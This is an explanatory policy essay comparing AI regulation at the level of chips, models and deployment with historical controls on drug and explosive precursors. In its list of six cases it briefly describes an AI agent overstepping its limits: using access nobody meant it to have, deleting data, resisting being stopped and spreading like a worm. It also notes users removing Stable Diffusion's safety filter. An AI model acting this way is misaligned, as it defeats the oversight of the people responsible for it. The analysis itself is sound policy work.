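# Regulating AI Inputs, Models or Deployments, and Which Layer Catches Which Risks

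## The stages at which AI can be regulated

A government that regulates how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence has to decide at which stage to apply the law. It can control the chips and data that go into an AI program, set conditions on the finished program, or regulate the products that people build on it and how they use them. This choice determines who has to comply, from a handful of chip firms to every employer with a screening tool, and which harms an inspector could notice.

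### From chips to a rejected job applicant

A hypothetical product that reads job applications and ranks the candidates would depend on a supply chain that starts with a few firms. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. Nvidia at that time held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

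The chips go into data centres. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

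The next stage is the developer, the organisation that trains the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this is done. Developers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge as they do so. They then train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A second, more selective round of training shapes how it behaves. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can write, summarise, code and do much else. A model with that range is called a general-purpose model, and the most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits the number of developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five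 to ten such firms in the United States.

An AI product combines one or more models with other components. ChatGPT, for example, combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, content filters and web access. In the hiring example, a software company licenses another company's model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on past hiring decisions and sells the resulting product to employers. That company is a downstream developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes downstream developers as a numerous, diverse and fast-growing group, ranging from individuals to large corporations.

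The deployer comes last. In this example, it is an employer who uses the product to decide whom to interview. The tool has learned from past hiring decisions to favor men, so a well-qualified woman gets no interview. The firm that made the chips could not have foreseen this harm.

| Stage | Who controls it | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | A few manufacturers, designers and cloud companies | Inputs |
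| Training data | Developers and those who supply them with data | Inputs |
| Training and the finished model | Developers | Model |
| Product built on the model | Downstream developers, or the developer itself | Deployment |
| Use in work or private life | Deployers and individual users | Deployment |

A layer is a stage in the development or use of AI at which the law can act. The input layer covers what a developer needs to build or run a model, chiefly chips and training data. The model layer covers the trained program, and the deployment layer covers its use in a product, service or decision. The layers overlap slightly. A downstream developer who fine-tunes a model is changing it, and a developer may use its own model inside the company (internal use) months before anyone outside can buy it.

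Real supply chains also branch. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, gives the example of a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer. Its developer buys the voice-recognition part from a second company and sells the finished tool to a hospital. One British regulator assesses the tool's safety, another oversees personal data and a third inspects the hospital's care. EU law simplifies such chains into three roles, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as model provider, system provider and deployer. How to split responsibility among them is a separate and hard question.

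### Two things called inputs

Writers on AI policy use the word "input" both for what a developer needs to make an AI model and for what a wrongdoer needs, besides AI, to hurt someone. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) separates the two, and one of its examples shows why. In 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalizes toxic molecules, and reversed the setting so that it favored them. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Restrictions on advanced chips would not have prevented this. To poison anyone, however, someone would still have to buy the ingredients and make one of the toxins, or find a company willing to make it.

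Besides AI, a wrongdoer needs physical materials, such as a chemical or synthetic DNA. Many of these are precursors, chemicals with lawful uses from which a drug, explosive or weapon can be made. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares chip controls to the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on precursors. The comparison supports acting early, but chips, unlike precursors, don't become part of the weapon. Restricting a precursor obstructs a poisoner whether the recipe came from a chatbot or a library, whereas restricting chips, which are used in data centres, obstructs only those wrongdoers who must train or run a large model themselves, and most don't need to.

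### Triggers and duties

Every regulatory law has a trigger (the fact that brings a model, firm or use under it) and a set of duties that follow. People often confuse the two when they argue about regulation.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used training compute to determine which developers it covered, but the duties it imposed did not concern compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, and the bill's threshold was 10^26. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, a developer over the threshold would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

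A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have applied at the deployment stage, when AI is used in decisions with a material effect on a person's access to things like jobs, loans or health care. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from companies that made, distributed or used such systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this could cover a very wide range of uses. An employer might plausibly have needed an impact assessment to post a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

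Some prefer a trigger based on the company, such as spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which lawyers call entity-based regulation. The best trigger is disputed, but the choice of trigger does not determine what the law requires. A statute could use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to identify a developer, then regulate how that developer vets its staff and guards its secrets, even though neither is a property of a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the rules were converging on similar duties but diverging on what to govern.

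A crude trigger can be sensible if it imposes few requirements automatically. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as the trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it without seeing trade secrets. The paper argues that compute should be used to select models for closer review, but that the review, rather than compute, should determine which safety measures a model needs.

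### Six cases

The harms differ in size and frequency, and six cases cover the range. Everyday harms happen often, and each does limited damage. A catastrophic risk is a possible event with mass casualties or comparable damage, which may happen only once.

1. A biased hiring tool ranks qualified applicants lower because of their sex, race or age. This is an everyday harm: each rejection affects one person, but the same tool may repeat it thousands of times, and the applicants seldom learn why they failed.
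2. A sexual deepfake is a fake explicit image of a real person, made without consent. Some programs, such as DeepNude, exist for nothing else, and general image generators can often do the job once a user gets round the filters. This too is an everyday harm.
3. A chatbot talks to a suicidal user over days or weeks, and its replies encourage self-harm or fail to steer the person towards help. Nobody in the chain intends it. It counts as an everyday harm because it strikes one person at a time, although the loss may be a life.
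4. In an AI-aided cyberattack, someone uses a model to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, run and change, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Most attacks are everyday harms (stolen data, ransom demands), but an attack on a power grid could be a catastrophe.
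5. In the case of an AI-aided biological weapon, a model helps a person or group to obtain, improve or spread a dangerous pathogen. They still need DNA, equipment and some skill at the bench. This is the plainest catastrophic risk of the six, and regulators cannot wait for a run of past cases to learn from.
6. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and access to files, that pursues a goal with little supervision. It acts outside its bounds when it uses access nobody meant it to have, deletes what it should have kept or resists being stopped. A lost database is an everyday harm; an agent that spreads through networks like a computer worm is a catastrophic risk, and it could start inside the developer's own offices.

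### Four tests for any layer

Four questions help to judge whether a layer suits a given case:

- Can a regulator or company tell harmful activity from harmless activity there?
- How few actors does somebody have to watch?
- How easily can a wrongdoer get round the check?
- Does the check act before the harm is irreversible?

When malicious customers are rare, even an accurate check can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose an AI company has a million customers, ten of whom are malicious, and its check flags 99% of the malicious customers and 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.9 of the ten malicious customers and about 10,000 of the other 999,990, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

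Catching all ten malicious customers would barely raise the share of flags that are right, because there are so many innocent customers to flag by mistake. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. The alternative is to check fewer customers. If the same ten people were among only 1,000 customers, such as those who have asked for something unusual, the same check would flag about ten malicious customers and about ten innocent ones, so about half the flags would be right.

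How much a high ratio of false flags to true ones matters depends on what the company does after a flag. If an employee spends ten minutes reviewing each flagged account, 10,010 flags take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one person's working year, which a large company can afford. If the company closes every flagged account, a thousand innocent customers lose their accounts for each wrongdoer it stops.

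Anderljung and Hazell give a formula for this trade-off that multiplies four ratios: the number of misuses to lawful uses, the average harm of a misuse to the average benefit of a use, the check's hit rate to its false-alarm rate, and the restriction's effect on misuse to its effect on use. With the figures above, and assuming one use per customer and a flag that blocks good and bad uses equally, the formula favours the restriction only if one misuse does more than about 1,010 times as much harm as one lawful use does good. A biological attack would far exceed that threshold, but a phishing email that most recipients delete probably would not reach it.

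The second test is the regulator's capacity. A small agency can get to know ten frontier developers quite well, but not every employer who buys software.

Physical things do better than files on the third test. A cloud company can cut a customer off from its chips, and two customers cannot use the same processing power at once. Anyone who holds a file of model weights can copy it at almost no cost and alter it. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

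The six cases differ sharply on the fourth test. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, and a court can order compensation. A platform can take down a deepfake, though copies may survive elsewhere. But nothing can undo a death or recall a pathogen once it is spreading. For most deliberate wrongdoing, society is content to find and punish the culprit afterwards. It makes exceptions where punishment would come too late to be much use, as with nuclear and chemical weapons.

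### Few actors early, clear signals late

No layer does well on all four tests, and the first two tend to conflict. Few actors operate early in the chain because chip factories and frontier training runs cost so much. One model can serve thousands of products, and each product can have thousands of users, so the number of actors to watch multiplies at every step.

Early signals of risk are weak because the same inputs can serve many purposes. One cluster of chips can train a model that is later used in a hiring tool, a chatbot and a cyberattack, so an order for chips shows how much computing power a buyer wants but very little about why. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes a chain of correlations between compute and risk. Compute correlates with how well a model learns its training task, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk. Each of these correlations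 is loose, so the overall correlation between compute and risk is looser still.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates chips as easy for an outsider to detect, count and deny access to, and their supply as highly concentrated. It rates trained models as hard to detect and count. These ratings make a good case for monitoring AI through chips, but none of the four properties concerns whether a use is harmful. The paper acknowledges that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside.

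Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but not what a particular user will do with it. In Anderljung and Hazell's example, a question about the most effective ways to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security team. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that policy faces the same difficulty, since restricting harmful cyber uses can also slow down defenders.

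Deployment provides context that is missing at earlier stages. An employer can compare how many men and women a hiring tool put forward, which no test of the model alone could have shown. A chatbot company can read a whole conversation when a single message would be misleading. But there are far more deployments than models, and regulators cannot see many of them. An attacker running a stolen or downloaded copy on rented machines will not submit it for inspection. For that reason, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* holds that rules on deployment alone cannot protect against the most severe risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls a focus on the early stages necessary but insufficient.

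This pattern has exceptions. DeepNude's purpose was obvious from the program itself, so the signal at the model layer was very strong. A phishing email can look just like marketing even at the moment of use. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model layer includes everyone who downloaded them rather than just a few actors.

Physical materials may be the most useful exception. A buyer orders the ingredients for a nerve agent late in a plot, when their intentions are starting to show but before anyone is hurt. The order also has to go through a supplier, who can ask what it is for.

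## What controls on precursor chemicals have achieved

Governments regulated precursor chemicals long before anyone proposed regulating AI chips, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Nearly all of these measurements concern illegal drugs, because drug prices, arrests and overdoses provide enough data to study, while bombings and poisonings are too rare.

### How a precursor law works

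The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers chemicals that can be used in homemade explosives but that farmers, firms and private people also buy for lawful reasons. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use chemicals on a restricted list above set concentrations. For a few of these, a country may license private buyers who have a good reason, up to a second, higher limit. Chemicals on another list stay on open sale, but sellers must report suspicious orders for anything on either list.

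A business can buy restricted chemicals without a licence, but only for its own trade. The seller has to ask what the purchase is for, and should refuse a firm whose line of work has no use for the chemical. Sellers also train their staff, and they keep records of sales because a bomb may be made long after the purchase. They must report any transaction, by any customer, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone intends to use the chemical to make illegal explosives. Online marketplaces must also look out for such transactions, but they are not liable for missing one if their procedures were reasonable.

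Much of the controls' effect comes from concentration limits. EU legislators decide how to treat a chemical by considering how dangerous it is, how much of it is traded, and whether a weaker version would still serve lawful users while being much less likely to end up in a bomb. If a weaker version will do, most lawful buyers can switch to it, which leaves few enough buyers of the strong version to check one by one.

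Drug laws often limit how much of a precursor one person can buy, and require an identity check and a logbook to catch repeat buyers.

The 2019 regulation replaced a 2013 one that let each country choose whether to license private buyers or register their purchases. The EU concluded that the older rules had not adequately kept precursors away from criminals. The new rules apply from February 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019). They let the European Commission add chemicals to the reporting list, because bomb-makers change their ingredients.

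### Methamphetamine: one big closure and many small limits

In mid-1995 US authorities closed a company that was illegally diverting chemicals to methamphetamine makers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the sudden loss of supply as a natural experiment, tracking the market before and after.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
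| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |

Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in policing or health care is an unlikely explanation. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, though, and the whole benefit disappeared in about a year and a half.

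According to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, just nine factories in the world produced methamphetamine's main precursors, which also go into cold remedies. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who credit the controls' success to the small number of companies making the precursors and warn that this success may be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin.

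Illicit drug producers responded to each new law by switching to whatever forms of the precursors remained unregulated. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) recounts how a 1988 federal law covered the precursors in bulk but not in tablets, and how later laws covered tablets but exempted some kinds of packaging. Eventually many producers were buying cold medicine in pharmacies, and between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted its sale. They limited how much customers could buy at once and required them to ask for it at the counter, and most also required identification.

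Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with those that did not yet. This is a better design than a single before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other events that year. They estimate that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Small laboratories were the most likely to close, so domestic production fell by less, about 25%.

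They found no evidence that people used less of the drug. The share of positive tests among employees and hospital patients did not change significantly, nor did drug arrests, and the purity-adjusted price did not rise. These are indirect measures of use, and the employee tests stop in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for a full year. But all of them are consistent with unchanged use, probably because imports from Mexico replaced the lost production. The laws still did some good by reducing production in home laboratories, which leave toxic waste behind.

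Mississippi later went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories there too, and again found no evidence of an effect on price.

In the Czech Republic, tighter rules from 2009 may have made the methamphetamine market worse. Before then, small "kitchen" producers bought medicines at local pharmacies. Afterwards, supplies came from neighbouring countries and organised groups with larger laboratories moved in, according to Petruželka and Barták (2020) in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*. Neither arrests nor non-fatal poisonings fell. A change in police priorities in 2013 complicates the comparison, but the figures show no sign that the market shrank.

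### What separated successes from failures

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed every study they could find that met fixed design standards. The 26 studies covered 37 interventions, of which 14 were effective. Controls on wholesale trade worked in five of ten cases, and controls on retail sales in seven of 25. Both closures of companies that had been diverting chemicals worked. After the second closure, in Mexico in 2007, treatment admissions there fell by 56%.

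The retail figure overstates the success of the pharmacy laws. Four of the seven successes were US state measures that reduced the number of laboratories, a much smaller achievement than reducing use of the drug.

According to Giommoni and colleagues, the successful interventions removed an ingredient that producers needed. The others failed mainly because they covered chemicals that drug makers weren't using, hit only small producers, or left other suppliers or routes open. As an example of the last problem, one study in the review found that US restrictions raised domestic methamphetamine producers' costs by 114% to 190%, but imports from Mexico offset 62% to 83% of the effect on price.

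The successes lasted longer for some drugs than for others. Methamphetamine markets usually recovered within four months to two years. Heroin markets took two to five years to recover from a 1989 US law, and a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine seems to have had effects for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine markets recovered sooner because methamphetamine makers can change their methods and move their laboratories more easily. If so, Dobkin and Nicosia were too pessimistic about cocaine and heroin, because a drug with many growers can still depend on a chemical with few substitutes.

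The cocaine result needs more support than it has. The price doubled and the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by about a third, which are large effects for one rule about one chemical. Giommoni and colleagues suggest checking whether other countries saw a similar disruption, as they should have, since every country gets its cocaine from South America. Of the 26 studies overall, 20 come from the United States and 23 concern methamphetamine. Seven had a high risk that some other event had affected the results. None examined how strictly the rules were enforced, and none covered fentanyl.

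### The fall in fentanyl deaths

If precursor controls caused the recent fall in US deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, they may have saved more lives this way than by restricting any other substance. US deaths involving fentanyl and similar drugs fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024 (Liu, 2026, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*). In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov and five colleagues argued in *Science* that a sudden loss of supply was a major reason for the fall. They suggested, less confidently, that Chinese action against precursor sellers had caused the loss.

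Their evidence comes from several places. The purity of seized fentanyl dropped at about the time deaths began to fall, and so did the number of seizures, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reports. Posts about fentanyl shortages on Reddit, an online forum, rose in July 2023 and stayed high through 2024, according to the Inter-American Dialogue (2026). Deaths also fell in Canada, which has quite different drug policies but whose producers buy precursors from China as well. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, add that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl hardly changed, so the cause was probably something specific to fentanyl. (Reuter is one of Vangelov's co-authors.)

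Some critics doubt the supply shock itself. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out that weaker fentanyl does not necessarily mean fewer bags on sale, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users. The epidemiologist Nabarun Dasgupta told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many users had cut back or no longer took the drug alone. *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (Stobbe, 2026) describes a theory from Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who link the earlier surge in deaths to pandemic stimulus payments and the later fall to the end of those payments. They also see the fall as a return to the long-run trend, according to the Cato Institute. A return to trend can't fully explain the fall, because *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* (Friedman, Palamar and colleagues,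 2026) found that deaths in 2024 went well below the trend.

Wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, is not a sufficient explanation either. Midgette and Reuter found that the share of naloxone-related ambulance calls in which someone had given the drug before the crew arrived rose only from about 16% to 20%.

China is harder to credit for the fall in deaths, mainly because deaths began to fall in mid-2023 and the American and Chinese presidents did not announce their agreement on precursors until that November. The Chinese embassy's count of 286 companies closed starts in October 2023. Liu lists further Chinese precursor controls that took effect in September 2024 and July 2025. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, notes that relations were still tense when deaths began to fall, and that Beijing would have wanted to advertise any crackdown.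 She says in Brookings' *The fentanyl pipeline and China’s role in the US opioid crisis* that China had announced an end to counter-narcotics cooperation in 2022.

Keith Humphreys, another of Vangelov's co-authors, replies that China may have started before the announcement. A former US official writing for Carnegie India (2026) describes months of quiet diplomacy before the summit, but this doesn't show that China was already enforcing controls. The US Drug Enforcement Administration found signs that Mexican producers had trouble getting ingredients, though its evidence is from 2024. Given these dates, Chinese controls fit the continuation of the fall much better than its start. Liu concludes that they may have contributed, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

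Even if Chinese controls helped, producers can get around them. When China banned all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, the trade moved from finished fentanyl to precursors, which Mexican groups then turned into the drug. The Cato Institute expects suppliers in India and Southeast Asia to fill any new gap in supply, or other synthetic opioids to replace fentanyl. By August 2025 deaths were already falling more slowly, and Vangelov and colleagues suspect that producers had found new sources.

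### Why explosives controls start in the shop

The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) recommends that controls on bomb precursors focus on retail sales, where controls on drug precursors have worked least well. The US government had mostly regulated import, manufacture, storage and bulk transport. The committee found little oversight of shops and even less of online sellers, although every chemical in its highest-priority group was for sale online.

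The two findings are compatible because the buyers are different. A drug trade needs a steady supply in bulk, which pharmacies cannot provide, and its customers don't care which country the drug comes from. A bomber may need only a small amount once, and a shop is the natural place to get it. Shop staff may also notice something odd about the customer and report it, which can start an investigation before an attack. Studies of prices or purity would not measure that benefit.

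The committee set out four options: banning sales to the public, licensing buyers, keeping a register of purchases, or adding training and reporting to the existing rules. It wanted a fuller analysis of costs before choosing among them. Nobody has shown how many bombings such controls prevented, but preliminary evidence from Europe suggested that they had reduced the amount of precursors on the market and helped the authorities investigate, while placing some burden on industry and lawful users.

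Substitution is as serious a problem with explosives as with drugs. When the authorities in Northern Ireland controlled individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its methods and did as much damage as before. The committee therefore advises controlling several chemicals together, and it ranked 28 chemicals in three groups that officials should keep revising. It also accepts that an attacker who cannot make a bomb may use a car, a knife or a gun instead.

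### Lists and purposes

People can evade a list of controlled chemicals by using one that isn't on it. Giommoni and colleagues describe "designer precursors", which chemists create to get round drug laws and which often have no lawful use. The EU brought nine more drug precursors under control from September 2026, while illegal production there was still expanding, according to the EUDA, its drugs agency.

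The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by combining a ban that depends on purpose with lists of chemicals. It counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Three lists determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit. The strictest list covers substances with almost no peaceful use, and the loosest covers chemicals that industry makes in large volumes.

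Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, and waterworks use it every day, but an army that puts it in a bomb breaks the treaty. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from a family that was not yet listed. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, and the member states added the family to the lists in 2019.

An inspector can check whether a chemical is on a list much more easily than what someone intends to do with it. The list lets inspectors routinely compare declarations and measure quantities, while the ban on purposes covers chemicals the list has missed. The EU explosives regulation also combines a list with a test of purpose, on a smaller scale. It restricts listed chemicals at set concentrations, but whether a seller must report a buyer depends on what the seller suspects the buyer is planning.

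### When controlling an input works

Three conditions account for most of these results.

The first is that there are few suppliers. A government can supervise nine factories or close one rogue company, and when governments have done so, the effect on the market was immediate. A government has much less control over thousands of pharmacies, or over chemical firms in a country whose cooperation depends on diplomatic relations.

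The second is that substitutes are poor. Suppose a control would double a drug's price if there were no substitutes. If substitution cancels a share *s* of that effect, the price rises by only (1 − *s*) × 100%. For US methamphetamine, *s* was between 0.62 and 0.83, which would give a rise of between 17% and 38%. The substitute may be another chemical, another country's product or, for a terrorist, another weapon, so a regulator who looks only for alternative chemicals will overestimate the control's effect.

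The third condition is a close link between the input and the harm. If most buyers are innocent, restrictions mainly burden them, as pharmacy limits on cold medicine did. The EU can ban private sales of some explosives precursors outright because private buyers have no lawful use for them at high concentrations.

Even when all three hold, the effect tends to wear off. A temporary effect is still useful for drugs, because a person who did not overdose during the shortage may live for decades. But delaying a single planned attack achieves little unless the police use the time to find the attacker.

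The inputs to AI meet these conditions unevenly. Training data mostly fails the first two because text and images are widely available and easy to copy, although a few specialised collections, such as data on dangerous pathogens, have a closer link to harm. Synthetic DNA, which is a physical material rather than an input to a model, meets the third better because the supplier can see which sequence the customer ordered. But a buyer may find a supplier who doesn't check. Advanced chips come from even fewer suppliers than methamphetamine precursors did, and a developer training a frontier model has no good substitute for them, but their link to harm is loose.

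## Controls on chips and cloud computing

Advanced chips are the AI input most like a controlled chemical because they are easy to count and withhold. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that outsiders can also detect a large training run by its electricity use.

The supply chain is even narrower than the dominance of TSMC and ASML suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging used in the best AI chips. They conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a known data centre.

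Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. But the large data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total.

Chips also differ from chemicals in three ways that matter for control. A smuggled chip keeps working for years, whereas a bomb-maker uses up a chemical precursor. A developer in Beijing can easily use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, but a chemical has to be physically present to be used. Chips are also less closely linked to harm, since the same ones can be used for harmless and dangerous work.

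Governments have tried or proposed four ways of controlling computing power.

| Instrument | Who reports what to whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | The exporter tells the US Commerce Department what it wants to ship, and to whom | Law, widened in November 2026 |
| Customer checks | A data centre or cloud company finds out who its customer is and who owns it | US law for customers tied to embargoed countries; a broader US order is repealed |
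| Reports of training runs | The developer tells the government about a very large run | Repealed at federal level in the US; law in the EU |
| Checks in hardware | The chip, its owner or an inspector confirms where it is or what it has done | Proposal |

### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters must apply to BIS for a licence to send a controlled chip to a restricted destination. BIS defines the controlled chips by their performance, and as with a list of controlled chemicals, companies can make products that fall just outside the definition. Nvidia sold such chips to Chinese customers after the first rules, and BIS widened the definition a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's most advanced machines.

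In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader scheme with licensing tiers for the whole world and controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

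The same November rule tightened the controls elsewhere by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers these five countries unusually likely sources of diverted chips.

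An export licence records what the buyer promised. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use the chips after the sale and whether they pass them on, but provide no way to check either.

### Customer checks

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

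The new rule narrows that exemption. An exporter needs a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule, as quoted by Johnson, also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect owners.

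"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips and running one takes only a few. The limit is therefore low enough to cover frontier training but far too high to stop anyone from running an existing model.

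Operators must count linked data centres as one, which makes it harder to split a big job between buildings. But a customer might still rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected companies. Ansari sees the same weakness in customer checks generally, because a customer rejected by one provider can go to others or to another country.

The US rule also uses a company's nationality as a stand-in for its purpose. It treats a Chinese drug company and a Chinese weapons laboratory alike if they rent enough chips, and it does not cover American fraudsters.

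A broader check would require cloud providers to ask any customer who wants a lot of computing power who they are and what they want it for, as banks do with new clients. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was meant to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would track each customer's total chip-hours and raise a warning as the total neared a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

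### Reports of large training runs

Executive Order 14110 also required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above a set amount of compute, and cloud companies to report very large clusters of chips. Both requirements ended when the order was revoked. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, the threshold for the AI Act's extra duties on the most capable models.

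Developers calculate the figures in these reports themselves. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check the figures or detect undeclared training runs.

Cloud companies could help, because they already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. Software can use these records to guess what the chips are being used for. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But if one job in a hundred is AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, about five in six of the jobs it flags will not be AI training. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

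Even a perfect report would show only that a developer is training a large model, so the government would still have to find out what the model can do.

### Checks in hardware

The proposed chip control closest to becoming law would verify where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as site inspections, statements from the company that holds the chips, and location signals from the chips.

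A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds, there and back, proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

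The method matters a good deal, and the bill lets the Commerce Department choose it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that even "periodic" inspections count as a sufficient mechanism. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The version Rehman read also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

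Recording what a chip has been doing is much harder than finding it. Ansari compares three designs:

- Chips such as the H100 already count their own operations. Using these counters would be cheap, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them.
- Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip could each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, until the owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.
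- A separate processor in a sealed case could watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. It is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

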